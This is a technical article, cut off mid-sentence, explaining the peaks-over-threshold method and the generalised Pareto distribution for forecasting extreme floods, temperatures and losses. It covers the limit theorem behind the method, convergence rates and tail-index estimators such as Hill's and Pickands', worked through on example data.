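# Forecasting extreme levels with the generalised Pareto distribution

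## What does it mean to forecast a level higher than any on record?

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest values of a quantity, such as the highest flood, the hottest day or the worst loss on a stock exchange. Its users usually need to know about events more extreme than any in their data. Coles (2001), in *An Introduction to Statistical Modeling of Extreme Values*, gives the example of a sea wall that has to hold for 100 years on a coast with ten years of measurements. A common way to estimate such extreme levels is the peaks-over-threshold method. It keeps only the observations above a high threshold, fits a two-parameter curve called the generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which they exceed it, and extends that curve to higher levels.

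*Statistical Prediction of Peaks Over a Threshold* (Padoan and Rizzelli, 2025) uses daily maximum temperatures in Milan for June to September from 1991 to 2023, a total of 3,140 days after excluding missing ones. The hottest was 11 August 2003, during that year's European heatwave, when the temperature reached 38.3°C. Forecasting a higher level would mean estimating, for example, how likely a summer day in Milan is to reach 39°C.

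The empirical distribution gives each of the n observations weight 1/n, so the estimated probability of exceeding a level is the share of observations above it. This works well for 34°C, since 169 of the 3,140 days were hotter, or 5.4%. No day was hotter than 39°C, so the estimated probability is zero. The estimate is also zero for both 38.4°C and 50°C, although anyone planning a hospital would treat 50°C as less likely.

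The empirical distribution gives a new record zero probability, which has to be wrong. If the days are independent and the climate is steady, the next summer day is as likely as any of the previous 3,140 to be the hottest of the 3,141, so it has a 1/3,141 chance of breaking the record. Over the next 3,140 days, the chance of a new record is one half.

### The vocabulary, on ten numbers

Suppose someone reads a river's level once a month and gets, in metres, 2.9, 4.2, 2.1, 3.4, 7.1, 2.8, 3.7, 2.5, 5.9 and 3.0. Sorted from smallest to largest, these readings are the order statistics of the sample: 2.1, 2.5, 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.4, 3.7, 4.2, 5.9, 7.1.

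To study the top of the sample, we keep the k largest observations, say k = 3. The next largest, 3.7, is the threshold t. The three readings above it (4.2, 5.9 and 7.1) are the exceedances, or peaks. The amounts by which they exceed it (0.5, 2.2 and 3.4) are the excesses. The share of readings above the threshold is k/n = 0.3.

The τ-quantile, written Q(τ), is the lowest level that a reading stays at or below with probability at least τ. In this sample the 0.9-quantile is 5.9 metres, because nine readings in ten are no higher. A return level is also a quantile: the level that readings exceed on average once in T readings is the quantile at τ = 1 − 1/T. So 5.9 metres is also the ten-month return level.

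The counting method fails here too, though slightly differently, because it cannot give a return level above the highest reading. The empirical 100-month and 1,000-month return levels are both 7.1 metres, which is that highest reading.

### What "once in 100 years" means

A "100-year flood" is a flood with a 1% chance of occurring in any given year. Such names for return levels are misleading because they suggest that the events come at regular intervals. If years are independent, a town that had a 100-year flood last year still has a 1% chance of another this year.

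The probability of at least one such flood in 100 years is 1 minus the probability of 100 years without one:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.634

If a flood has a 1% chance of occurring each year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one in a century is about 63%. The chance of exactly one year with such a flood is 37%, and the chance of two or more is 26%. The average wait is 100 years, but about half of all waits are shorter than 69 years.

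Some people make the opposite mistake and take a 1% chance per year for a 1% chance per century, which EARTH Magazine's *The '100-year flood' fallacy* warns against. The US Geological Survey (USGS), the federal agency that gauges American rivers, says in *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* that a house in the 100-year floodplain has a 26% chance of at least one flood during a 30-year mortgage. The agency's *floods recurrence intervals and 100 year floods* explains that its hydrologists have been moving to the phrase "1-percent annual exceedance probability" because the older wording led people to think about the number of years until the next flood.

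The term "1,000-year return level" may also lead readers to ask what the climate will be like in 1,000 years, which no record of past levels can tell them. Coles recommends reading it as a level with a small probability of occurring in a given year under present conditions. The data can support only that reading, and even then we must assume that the years on record resemble the present one.

### Estimating a level and forecasting an event

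"Predicting extremes" can mean three tasks, and one data set is enough to show how they differ. Coles analyses 48 years of daily rainfall, or 17,531 days. More than 30 mm fell on 152 of those days.

One task is to estimate a high quantile, such as the 100-year return level, which is the daily rainfall exceeded on average once a century. If the climate is stable, the true level is a constant, which Coles estimates at 106.3 mm.

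Another task is to give a confidence interval for that constant, a range of values compatible with the data. Coles first computes a symmetric interval, from 65.6 to 147.0 mm, but rejects it because rainfall had passed 65.6 mm six times in the 48 years, so 65.6 mm can hardly be the level exceeded once in a hundred years. An interval built directly from the likelihood (the probability of the observed data under each candidate value) runs from 81.6 to 185.7 mm. It extends much further above the estimate than below it, because 48 years of data rule out low values far more firmly than high ones.

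The remaining task is to forecast how much rain will fall the next time a day brings more than 30 mm. If we treat Coles's fitted curve as exact, there is a 95% probability that the amount will be between 30.2 and 69.3 mm. With unlimited data and a correct model, the confidence interval for the 100-year level would shrink to a point, but the forecast range for a single future day would settle at a fixed width, because rainfall differs from one wet day to another however well we know the climate.

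Statisticians call the uncertainty about the constant epistemic and the randomness of the event itself aleatoric. Risk assessments usually report an extreme quantile with its interval, and Padoan and Rizzelli object that this covers only the epistemic part. The objection seems right, and it matters in practice because a reader could mistake 185.7 mm, which is a bound on a parameter, for the most rain that could fall. The forecast of 30.2 to 69.3 mm covers only the aleatoric part, since it ignores the error in the fit. Bayesian methods account for that error by averaging the forecast over the parameter values that remain plausible.

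Pacifici, Padoan and Mysiak (2025), in *Predicting hazards of climate extremes*, ask what range of damage a planner should expect if an extreme event happened tomorrow. They use 4,055 records of economic losses and deaths from floods, storms and extreme temperatures in the European Union between 1980 and 2023. Given a loss at least as bad as the worst 1% of past events, they forecast with 95% probability that it would be between about €5 billion and €37 billion. This range extends slightly above the largest daily loss on record, which was about €35 billion in Germany in July 2021. The forecast is conditional on such an event happening and does not give the probability that one will.

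### Peaks over threshold in four steps

The method runs as follows.

1. Choose a threshold t. It should be high enough for the generalised Pareto curve to describe what lies above it, and low enough to leave a workable number of exceedances.
2. Fit the curve to the k excesses. This yields two numbers, the tail index γ and the scale σ.
3. Extend the fitted curve past the largest observation and read off the probabilities or return levels.
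4. Check the fit. Compare the curve with the observed excesses, and repeat the exercise at other thresholds to see whether γ holds steady.

A curve that misses the extremes already on record is unlikely to get higher ones right, but a good match with the record does not prove that the curve holds beyond it. Coles admits that extrapolation takes a leap of faith, but argues that engineers have to extrapolate anyway and do better with a method that has some rationale.

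The generalised Pareto distribution gives the probability that an excess is larger than y:

P(X − t > y, given X > t) = (1 + γy/σ)^(−1/γ)

When γ = 0 the formula becomes exp(−y/σ), the exponential distribution. Multiplying by k/n, the share of observations above the threshold, turns this into the probability that any one observation exceeds t + y. Solving for the level that observations exceed on average once in m gives the return level:

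x = t + (σ/γ) × [(mk/n)^γ − 1]

or x = t + σ log(mk/n) when γ = 0.

The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess. The tail index γ determines how quickly large excesses become rare, and its sign separates three types of tail. If γ is negative, the tail is short and no value can lie above t − σ/γ. If γ is zero, the tail is light and has no upper limit, but probabilities fall off exponentially. If γ is positive, the tail is heavy and probabilities fall off only as a power of the level, so events many times larger than the threshold remain plausible.

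The river example shows how much the forecast depends on γ. Three excesses are far too few to estimate σ or γ, so we set σ = 2 metres, close to the average excess, and try three values of γ.

| Tail index γ | Type of tail | Upper limit | Level exceeded once in 100 readings | Level exceeded once in 1,000 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | short | 13.7 m | 8.6 m | 10.5 m |
| 0 | light | none | 10.5 m | 15.1 m |
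| 0.2 | heavy | none | 13.4 m | 25.0 m |

The highest reading was 7.1 metres. Going from a once-in-100-readings event to a once-in-1,000 event raises the forecast level by about 2 metres with a short tail, 4.6 with a light tail and more than 11 with a heavy tail. The type of tail is often uncertain in real data. For the rainfall series, Coles estimates γ at 0.184, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.418, which only just excludes a light tail (γ = 0).

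For Milan, with the threshold at 34°C and k = 169, Padoan and Rizzelli obtain γ = −0.34 and σ = 1.65 by maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed excesses most probable. Under this fit the tail is short, with an upper limit of 38.84°C, so a day of 39°C is impossible. A second standard method, which uses weighted averages of the sorted excesses, gives γ = −0.29 and σ = 1.59. This raises the limit to 39.46°C, and the estimated chance of exceeding 39°C is about 0.001%, or one summer day in roughly 100,000. Their Bayesian analysis gives a 95% probability that the limit lies between 38.43 and 42.54°C.

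The method replaces the zero probability that the empirical distribution gives to levels above the record, but the answer here depends on a difference of 0.05 in γ, and 169 hot days are too few to estimate γ that precisely. The calculation also assumes that the days are independent, which Padoan and Rizzelli acknowledge is a simplification, and that the climate was the same in the summers of 1991 and 2023.

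The main alternative is to fit a related family, the generalised extreme value distribution, to only the highest value of each year. Coles considers this wasteful when the full daily record is available, because it discards the second-worst storm of a bad year even if that storm was worse than any in the surrounding years.

Hydrologists were modelling excesses over thresholds long before the general theory existed, but they assumed an exponential distribution, which fixes γ at zero. Two papers in the mid-1970s made the case for the wider generalised Pareto family. Balkema and de Haan (1974), in *Residual life time at great age*, studied how much longer something will last given that it has already lasted a long time, which is the same problem as the size of an excess given that an observation has passed a high threshold. Pickands (1975), in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics*,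 used the top of a sample to estimate the probabilities of future very large observations, under a condition that all common continuous distributions satisfy. Both papers rely on a limit theorem, by which the excesses of a very wide class of distributions come to follow the generalised Pareto form as the threshold rises. Davison and Smith (1990), in *Models for exceedances over high thresholds*, then developed the statistical methods in detail, including likelihood methods for fitting the distribution and a plot of average excesses to help choose the threshold.

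## Why do excesses over a high threshold follow a generalised Pareto distribution?

The peaks-over-threshold method fits the same two-parameter family of distributions to extreme floods, temperatures and financial losses, although these quantities have very different distributions overall. A limit theorem, usually named after Pickands, Balkema and de Haan, justifies this. For a wide class of distributions, the distribution of excesses approaches a generalised Pareto as the threshold rises, much as the distribution of averages approaches a normal under the central limit theorem. Thresholds used with real data fall short of the limit, so the accuracy of the fit depends on how close they come to it.

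### The theorem and its condition

The condition for the theorem concerns maxima. Let F(x) be the probability that an observation is at most x. The largest of n independent observations is at most x with probability F(x)^n. As n grows the maximum drifts upwards, so it can only have a limiting distribution after shifting and rescaling. Statisticians say that F lies in a domain of attraction if there are shifts b_n and positive scales a_n for which F(a_n x + b_n)^n approaches a limit that is not concentrated on a single point. Fisher and Tippett in 1928 and Gnedenko in 1943 established that, up to a change of origin and units, this limit must be

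G(x) = exp(−(1 + γx)^(−1/γ))

for some number γ. This is the generalised extreme value distribution, the family that hydrologists fit to annual maxima.

The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem is then as follows. F lies in the domain of attraction with tail index γ if and only if there is a positive function s(t) such that, as the threshold t rises towards the upper end of the distribution,

P(X − t > s(t)y, given X > t) → (1 + γy)^(−1/γ)

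for every y > 0 with 1 + γy > 0. When γ = 0 the right-hand side is exp(−y). The convergence is uniform, as Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, note, so the largest gap between the two sides over all y shrinks to zero. In practice, a statistician picks a high t, writes σ for the unknown s(t), and treats the limit as exact.

A short calculation connects the two limits. When F is close to 1, F^n is close to exp(−n(1 − F)), so the limit for maxima amounts to

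n × P(X > b_n + a_n x) → (1 + γx)^(−1/γ).

The right-hand side is 1 at x = 0, so dividing the left-hand side by its value at x = 0 does not change the limit. The result of the division is P(X > b_n + a_n x, given X > b_n), the tail of the excesses over the threshold b_n on the scale a_n. The excesses therefore have the same γ as the annual maxima.

### Why no other family can appear

De Haan (1971), in *Weak Limits of Residual Life Times*, proved the result for distributions with no upper limit, and introduced it by asking how much longer a light bulb will last if it has already burned for t hours. The proof relies on the fact that raising the threshold in two steps must give the same answer as raising it in one.

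Suppose that the rescaled excesses over t have a limiting tail S(y), the probability that a rescaled excess is larger than y. Now raise the threshold by y units. The observations that remain are still observations above a high threshold, so their excesses must have the same limit S, although perhaps on a different scale. Let m(y) be the ratio of the new scale to the old one. To get y units above the old threshold and then x new units further, an observation has to pass both stages, so

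S(y + x·m(y)) = S(x) × S(y).

Swapping x and y leaves the right-hand side unchanged. Since S is strictly decreasing, the arguments on the left must also agree: y + x·m(y) = x + y·m(x). This rearranges to (m(x) − 1)/x = (m(y) − 1)/y for all x and y, which is possible only if m(x) = 1 + cx for some constant c. So the scale has to change along a straight line as the threshold rises, and the equation becomes

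S(x + y + cxy) = S(x) × S(y).

If c = 0, the equation becomes S(x + y) = S(x)S(y), whose only decreasing solutions are exponential. If c is not zero, write u = 1 + cx and v = 1 + cy. Then uv = 1 + c(x + y + cxy), so S, as a function of u, maps products to products and must be a power of u. Choosing the units so that S starts with slope −1 makes the power −1/c, which gives S(x) = (1 + cx)^(−1/c), where c is the tail index γ. De Haan could rule out negative c because his distributions had no upper limit. For distributions with a finite upper end, the same equation with negative c gives the short-tailed members of the family.

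### Threshold stability

For an exact generalised Pareto distribution, the same rule holds at every threshold and not only in the limit. Suppose the excess Y over t has tail index γ and scale σ, and raise the threshold to t + u. Then

P(Y > u + y, given Y > u) = [(1 + γ(u + y)/σ) / (1 + γu/σ)]^(−1/γ) = (1 + γy/(σ + γu))^(−1/γ).

The excesses over t + u again follow a generalised Pareto distribution, with the same γ and scale σ + γu. This property, called threshold stability, holds as long as σ + γu is positive, meaning that the new threshold lies below any upper limit.

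For the Milan temperatures, the maximum likelihood fit at 34°C had γ = −0.34 and σ = 1.65. The same fit implies a scale of 1.65 − 0.34 × 2 = 0.97 for excesses over 36°C. The upper limit does not change, because its distance from the threshold, σ/0.34, shrinks by the same two degrees that the threshold rose. With a heavy tail, the scale grows as the threshold rises. In the river example with γ = 0.2 and σ = 2 metres, raising the threshold by 5 metres increases the scale to 3 metres, so water that passes the higher threshold tends to exceed it by more.

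When γ is below 1, the average excess is σ/(1 − γ), so under the model it changes linearly with the threshold, with slope γ/(1 − γ). Davison and Smith's plot of average excesses is therefore useful for judging a threshold.

Threshold stability also permits extrapolation. If γ and σ are known at a threshold with plenty of data above it, they determine the distribution of excesses over a higher threshold with no data above it. For real data, the property holds only approximately.

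### Where the fit is exact, and where it fails

Dividing P(X > t + y) by P(X > t) shows that the generalised Pareto form holds at every threshold t for three textbook distributions.

| Distribution | P(X > x) | P(excess over t > y) | γ | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential with mean μ | exp(−x/μ) | exp(−y/μ) | 0 | μ |
| Pareto, for x ≥ 1 | x^(−α) | (1 + y/t)^(−α) | 1/α | t/α |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 1 − x | 1 − y/(1 − t) | −1 | 1 − t |

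The exponential distribution is memoryless, so a component with an exponential lifetime has the same distribution of remaining life however long it has run. In a Pareto distribution, the scale of the excesses grows in proportion to the threshold. With α = 2, a quarter of the observations above 10 also exceed 20, and a quarter of those above 1,000 also exceed 2,000. For a uniform distribution on [0, 1], observations above 0.9 are spread evenly between 0.9 and 1.

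The theorem fails for the geometric distribution, which describes, for example, the number of tosses of a fair coin needed to get the first head. Half of all counts above 10 are exactly 11, and however high the threshold, half of the excesses share a single value. A generalised Pareto distribution gives every single value zero probability, and rescaling the excesses cannot spread out the half that coincide. De Haan proved that in the light-tailed case the probability of hitting a level exactly must become negligible compared with the probability of exceeding it. For the fair coin, these two probabilities are equal at every possible count.

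The result also fails for some continuous distributions. If P(X > x) = 1/log x for x above e, then half of the observations above t exceed t², and a quarter exceed t⁴. The upper quartile of the excesses is therefore roughly t² times their median, and this ratio grows without bound as t increases. In a generalised Pareto distribution the ratio depends only on γ, so no value of γ gives a heavy enough tail. Distributions with tails this heavy rarely come up in practice.

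### The normal distribution at a threshold of 2

The normal distribution satisfies the condition with γ = 0, so the excesses of normal observations approach an exponential distribution as the threshold rises. They approach it very slowly, which makes the normal a good example of how the theorem works at thresholds people use in practice.

The calculation uses the reciprocal hazard, r(t) = (1 − F(t))/f(t), which is the probability of exceeding t divided by the density at t. It has the same units as the observations. For an exact generalised Pareto tail, r(t + y) = σ + γy, a straight line with slope γ. For any other smooth distribution, r(t) can serve as the scale at threshold t, and its slope r′(t) as a local tail index. If r′(t) approaches a constant as t rises, the theorem applies and the constant is γ.

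For the standard normal distribution, r′(t) = t·r(t) − 1, which tends to zero as t increases. At t = 2, r = 0.421 and r′ is still −0.157. The table compares the true probabilities of exceeding higher levels, given an observation above 2, with three approximations. The first is the limiting exponential distribution with σ = 0.421. The second has the same scale but uses the local tail index, γ = −0.157. The third is the generalised Pareto distribution with the same mean and variance as the true excesses, which has γ = −0.109 and σ = 0.414.

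| Level | True probability | γ = 0 | γ = −0.157 | γ = −0.109 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.273 | 0.305 | 0.269 | 0.274 |
| 3 | 0.059 | 0.093 | 0.051 | 0.061 |
| 3.5 | 0.0102 | 0.0284 | 0.0054 | 0.0099 |

The limiting value γ = 0 overstates the chance of passing 3 by more than half, while the local value understates it by less. The distribution that matches the mean and variance gives probabilities within about 3% of the true ones at all three levels, even though its γ is neither the limiting value nor the local one.

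This happens because r(t) is curved for the normal distribution. Its slope is −0.157 at 2 and −0.086 at 3. A generalised Pareto distribution has one slope for the whole range of excesses, so the best choice is a compromise between the steeper slope at the threshold and the gentler slopes above it. *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (Belzile and Davison, 2020) describes an exact version of this, which Richard Smith derived in 1987. For any level above t, the true conditional probability equals a generalised Pareto probability with scale r(t) and a tail index equal to the slope of r at some point between t and that level. With t = 2 and a level of 3, the required tail index is −0.127, which is the slope of r at about 2.33.

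In their 2026 review, Belzile and Davison fitted the generalised Pareto distribution by maximum likelihood to ten million normal exceedances, so that sampling error was negligible. With thresholds at the 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 quantiles, the fitted values of γ were −0.123, −0.117 and −0.088, while the local values were −0.270, −0.203 and −0.127. All three fitted curves followed the true quantiles closely down to conditional probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. Fisher and Tippett noticed in 1928 that a negative shape parameter describes the largest of a finite number of normal observations better than the limiting form does.

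The lognormal distribution, which describes a variable whose logarithm is normal, is a more striking case from the same review. Its limiting tail index is also zero, but with a threshold at the 0.8 quantile the best-fitting value is 0.28, which looks heavy-tailed. A forecaster who set γ = 0 would put the 0.999 quantile at about half its true value, whereas the fitted curve overestimates it by only 3%. Belzile and Davison compared fitted and true quantiles for eleven distributions whose tails are not exactly generalised Pareto, using a million exceedances each time. With the threshold at the 0.8 quantile, the fitted 0.999 quantile was within 4% of the truth for nine of them, and 7% and 11% too high for the other two. With the threshold at the 0.99 quantile, the error was at most 0.5% in every case.

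So the theorem is a good reason to use the generalised Pareto family, but not to fix γ at its limiting value, even when that value is known. A negative estimate of γ does not prove that the quantity has an upper limit, since normally distributed data, which have no upper limit, also give negative estimates. As Belzile and Davison warn, the value of γ that a fit estimates changes with the threshold, so forecasts far above the data are biased.

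### How quickly the limit arrives

The theorem guarantees that the approximation error vanishes as the threshold rises, but it does not give the rate. Most results about the rate also assume the second-order condition. This condition requires that, at high thresholds, the error curve keeps a fixed shape while its size shrinks roughly like a power of the probability of exceeding the threshold.

To put this in symbols, let U(v) be the once-in-v return level, Q(1 − 1/v). The condition of the theorem is equivalent to

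(U(vx) − U(v))/a(v) → (x^γ − 1)/γ as v grows,

for every x > 0, where a(v) is the scale at the threshold U(v). This is the return-level formula in the limit: it gives the distance from a once-in-v level to a level x times rarer. The second-order condition requires a function A(v), which tends to zero and eventually keeps the same sign, such that

[(U(vx) − U(v))/a(v) − (x^γ − 1)/γ] / A(v) → ∫₁ˣ w^(γ−1) ∫₁ʷ z^(ρ−1) dz dw.

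The square brackets contain the approximation error. A(v) gives its size, and the double integral gives its shape, which depends only on γ and a number ρ ≤ 0. Because |A(vx)|/|A(v)| → x^ρ, ρ determines how fast the error shrinks as the threshold rises. If ρ = −1, making exceedances ten times rarer makes the error ten times smaller. If ρ = −1/2, it makes the error about three times smaller. If ρ = 0, the error shrinks more slowly than any negative power of v.

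Belzile and Davison explain in their review that, for smooth distributions, A(v) = r′(U(v)) − γ, the difference between the local tail index and the limiting one. Papastathopoulos and Tawn (2011) use the same difference in *Extended Generalised Pareto Models for Tail Estimation* to compare how quickly different models approach the limit.

Two examples show how much the speed of convergence can vary. If P(X > x) = 1/(1 + x²), then γ = 1/2 and A(v) = −1/(2(v − 1)), so ρ = −1. At a threshold that one observation in 100 exceeds, the local tail index is 0.495, close to its limit of 1/2. Convergence is much slower for the standard normal distribution, which has ρ = 0. A is −0.157 at the level 2, which about one observation in 44 exceeds, and still −0.039 at 4.75, which one in a million exceeds. Exceedances become about 23,000 times rarer between these levels, but the magnitude of A falls only fourfold.

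According to *Penultimate Analysis of the Conditional Multivariate Extremes Tail Model* (2019), the error of the limiting form is of order 1/log n for the largest of n normal observations. Halving this error requires squaring the sample size, for example from a thousand to a million. Replacing the limiting tail index with one suited to the finite sample reduces the error to order 1/(log n)².

No one can estimate ρ or A from a data set with any confidence. Belzile and Davison consider the second-order functions useful in theory but extremely difficult to estimate, and doubt that they can be used in data analysis. These functions are mainly useful in proofs, where they control quantities such as the bias of an estimated tail index.

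### From distribution functions to densities

The approximation so far is for the probability of exceeding a level. A forecaster who issues a predictive density needs it to be close to the true density, which is a stronger requirement.

The density 1 + sin(200πx) on the interval from 0 to 1 oscillates between 0 and 2 a hundred times, but its distribution function stays within 0.0032 of the uniform one. An observation falls where the oscillating density exceeds 1 with probability 0.82 under that density and 0.50 under the uniform one. Close distribution functions guarantee similar probabilities for events of the form "at most x", and hence for single intervals, but not for events made up of many pieces. They also don't guarantee similar densities at the value that eventually occurs.

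The Hellinger distance H between two densities f and h is a measure that does control these events. Its square is

H² = ∫ (√f(x) − √h(x))² dx.

The Hellinger distance H is zero when the densities f and h are equal, and the probabilities they give to any event differ by at most H. A small Hellinger distance therefore implies close distribution functions, but the oscillating density shows that the converse is false.

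Padoan and Rizzelli (2023), in *Strong Convergence of Peaks Over a Threshold*, determined how fast this distance shrinks for excesses. They assumed that F is twice differentiable and satisfies a smooth version of the second-order condition, and compared the density of the rescaled excesses with the limiting generalised Pareto density. For γ ≥ 0 they found constants c and C such that, at all sufficiently high thresholds,

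c|A(v)| ≤ H ≤ C|A(v)|, with v = 1/(1 − F(t)).

Earlier work had established the rate |A| for distribution functions, so the stronger requirement does not slow convergence. The lower bound means that no proof could give a faster rate.

Their 2023 paper also gave the upper bound for γ between −1/2 and 0, and in 2025 Padoan and Rizzelli extended the two-sided result to all γ > −1/2. This range covers most environmental data, for which Belzile and Davison consider values between −0.5 and 0.25 realistic. Below −1/2 the distance shrinks more slowly, at the rate |A|^(−1/(2γ)), because the true density and its approximation end at slightly different points. When γ is that negative, much of the probability lies close to the upper limit, and any probability between the two end-points counts fully towards the distance. Shifting the approximation so that the end-points agree restores the rate |A|.

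For the normal distribution, for example, the Hellinger distance between the true density of the excesses and the limiting exponential density is 0.087 at a threshold of 2, or 0.55 times |A|. At the one-in-a-million threshold it is 0.026, or 0.65 times |A|. A forecaster cannot do this calculation for real data, because the constants c and C and the threshold above which the bounds hold all depend on the unknown distribution. The bounds also apply only to approximations that use the limiting γ. A γ chosen to suit the threshold in use can give a considerably closer approximation, as it did for the normal and lognormal distributions.

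The Hellinger distance limits absolute errors in probability but not relative ones, which is a weakness for anyone interested in the far tail. Among normal observations above 2, about 0.14% exceed 4. The limiting exponential gives 0.87%, about six times the true figure, but the difference is less than one percentage point and hardly affects the distance.

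## How are the tail index and the scale estimated from the largest observations?

Excesses over a high threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, so the tail can be described by two parameters, the tail index γ and the scale σ. There are five standard methods for estimating them from the k largest observations: Hill's estimator, Pickands' estimator, the moment estimator, probability-weighted moments and maximum likelihood. Their estimates agree when there is enough data and the tail is suitable, but can differ widely when there is little data, as a sample of five numbers shows.

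Let X_1 be the largest observation, X_2 the next largest and so on, so that the threshold is t = X_(k+1). Suppose the five largest are 100, 50, 33.3, 25 and 20, and the next is 16.7. The ith largest is 100/i, which makes these the evenly spaced quantiles of a tail where P(X > x) is proportional to 1/x. That is a Pareto tail with γ = 1, and the scale of its excesses over 16.7 is also 16.7. A good method should therefore give γ close to 1 and σ close to 16.7. The excesses are 83.3, 33.3, 16.7, 8.3 and 3.3. (The calculations below use unrounded values.)

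### Hill's estimator

The most widely used estimator for heavy tails comes from Hill (1975), in *A simple general approach to inference about the tail of a distribution*. It assumes that the tail above t is an exact power of the level:

P(X > x, given X > t) = (x/t)^(−1/γ)

Under this assumption, log(X/t) is larger than s with probability exp(−s/γ), so it follows an exponential distribution with mean γ. The maximum likelihood estimate of an exponential mean is the sample average, which gives

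γ_Hill = (1/k) × [log(X_1/t) + … + log(X_k/t)]

The logarithms of the five numbers are 1.79, 1.10, 0.69, 0.41 and 0.18, and their average is 0.83. The variance of an exponential variable is the square of its mean, so the estimator has variance γ²/k. The standard error here is therefore 0.83/√5 = 0.37. The estimate is below 1 because five evenly spaced quantiles leave out the very large values that such a tail occasionally produces. With 50 evenly spaced quantiles, the estimate rises to 0.96.

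Hill's method does not estimate the scale separately. In a Pareto tail σ = γt, so the scale here is 0.83 × 16.7 = 13.9. The return-level formula then simplifies to t × (mk/n)^γ, which Weissman proposed in 1978.

Maximum likelihood for the generalised Pareto distribution treats γ and σ as separate unknowns and estimates γ with variance (1 + γ)²/k. This variance is four times that of Hill's estimator when γ = 1 and 36 times when γ = 0.2, so matching Hill's standard error at γ = 0.2 takes 36 times as many exceedances. Hill's estimator has the smaller variance only because it assumes σ = γt, which leaves one number to estimate.

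The assumption requires γ to be positive. Hill's estimate is an average of positive logarithms, so it cannot be negative. If the true γ is zero or negative, the estimate tends to zero, so it would not be useful for the Milan temperatures.

Hill's estimate also depends on the zero point of the measurements. Adding a constant to every observation leaves the true γ unchanged, but it changes the ratios X_i/t. If we add 100 to the five numbers and their threshold, Hill's estimate drops from 0.83 to 0.20. A hydrologist who measures a river's height from sea level would therefore get a different estimate of the tail index from one who measures it from the river bed. This matters less for financial returns, which have a natural zero.

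Aban and Meerschaert developed a shifted version of Hill's estimator that also estimates the origin s of the power law. In their model, the excesses over the threshold t are generalised Pareto with positive γ and σ = γ(t − s). Because s must be estimated as well as γ, the shifted version should lose most of Hill's advantage in variance.

### Two estimators for tails of any type

Pickands proposed an estimator in 1975 that works for every real γ. Consider the levels exceeded once in v, once in 2v and once in 4v observations. Under the generalised Pareto form, the gap between the upper two is 2^γ times the gap between the lower two. With a light tail the gaps are equal, with a heavy tail they widen, and with a short tail they narrow. Replacing the levels by order statistics gives

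γ_Pickands = log₂[(X_m − X_2m) / (X_2m − X_4m)]

where m is any whole number and the method uses the top 4m observations. Adding a constant to the data cancels out of the differences, and changing the units cancels out of the ratio. The scale of the excesses over X_4m is γ(X_2m − X_4m)/(2^γ − 1).

With m = 1, the five numbers give log₂(50/25), which is exactly 1. This perfect answer is an accident of using exact quantiles. If the largest value had been 75, the estimate would have been 0, and if it had been 150, the estimate would have been 2. Dekkers and de Haan (1989), in *On the Estimation of the Extreme-Value Index and Large Quantile Estimation*, proved that the estimator is asymptotically normal, with variance

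γ²(2^(2γ+1) + 1) / [2(2^γ − 1) log 2]² / m

For m = 1 and γ = 1, Pickands' estimator has a standard error of 2.2. In terms of k = 4m, its variance is 18.7/k at γ = 1 and 13.0/k at γ = 0, compared with 4/k and 1/k for maximum likelihood. The variance is larger because Pickands' estimator uses only three order statistics.

The moment estimator uses all k exceedances. Dekkers, Einmahl and de Haan (1989), in *A Moment Estimator for the Index of an Extreme-Value Distribution*, kept Hill's average of logarithms, M1, and added the average of their squares, M2:

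γ_moment = M1 + 1 − ½ / (1 − M1²/M2)

If γ is positive, the logarithms are nearly exponential. The mean square of an exponential variable is twice the square of its mean, so M1²/M2 is close to 1/2 and the terms after M1 cancel, leaving Hill's estimate. If γ is negative, M1 tends to zero and M1²/M2 tends to (1 − 2γ)/(2 − 2γ), which makes the remaining terms equal γ. So M1 estimates the positive part of γ and the remaining terms estimate the negative part. The quantile formula of Dekkers and colleagues implies a scale of t × M1 when the estimate of γ is positive or zero, and t × M1 × (1 − γ) when it is negative.

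The variance is (1 + γ²)/k for γ ≥ 0. For γ < 0 it is 1/k times

(1 − γ)²(1 − 2γ) × [4 − 8(1 − 2γ)/(1 − 3γ) + (5 − 11γ)(1 − 2γ)/((1 − 3γ)(1 − 4γ))]

For the five numbers, M1 = 0.83 and the correction, which should be zero for a heavy tail, is −0.58, so the estimate is 0.26. The method takes logarithms of the observations themselves, so its estimate, like Hill's, depends on where zero is set. Adding 100 to the data changes the estimate to 0.09.

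### Probability-weighted moments

Hosking and Wallis applied probability-weighted moments to the generalised Pareto distribution in 1987, and hydrologists use them widely. The method matches two averages. Let a be the average excess, and let b be the average of the smaller of two excesses picked at random. The smaller of the two is above y only if both are, so its tail is the square of the original one. For a generalised Pareto distribution the square is again generalised Pareto, with γ and σ both halved. The two averages are therefore

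a = σ/(1 − γ) and b = σ/(2 − γ),

and solving for the parameters gives

γ = 2 − a/(a − b) and σ = ab/(a − b).

To compute b from sorted excesses Y_1 ≥ … ≥ Y_k, we multiply the sum of w_i × Y_i by 2/k, where the weight w_i estimates the probability that another excess is larger than Y_i. A simple choice is w_i = i/k. Another is w_i = (i − 1)/(k − 1), which makes b exactly the average of the smaller excess over all pairs of different excesses. The two weights differ by at most 1/k, so the choice hardly matters in a large sample.

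With five numbers, the choice of weights matters a great deal. The average excess is a = 29. The weights i/k give b = 20 and γ = 2 − 29/9 = −1.2, a short tail. The fitted scale is 64.4, so the upper limit is 69.4, which is below one of the observations, 100. The pairwise weights (i − 1)/(k − 1) give b = 10.5, γ = 2 − 29/18.5 = 0.43 and σ = 16.5. Most of the difference in b is due to the largest excess, 83.3. It is never the smaller of a pair, so its pairwise weight is zero, while its weight under i/k is 1/5.

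Neither answer is close to 1, and more data of this kind would not fix that. When γ ≥ 1, the true average excess is infinite, so a has no finite value to estimate. *The coupling method in extreme value theory* (2019) therefore restricts the estimator to γ < 1, as consistency requires. With the pairwise weights, the formula cannot produce a value of 1 or more, because b is always positive. On 50 evenly spaced quantiles of the same tail, the two sets of weights give 0.60 and 0.67, which are close to each other but still well below the true value.

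A usable standard error requires more than consistency. As *Threshold selection for wave heights* (2021) explains, the usual proof of asymptotic normality needs excesses with a finite variance, which means γ < 1/2. Within that range the variance of the estimated γ is

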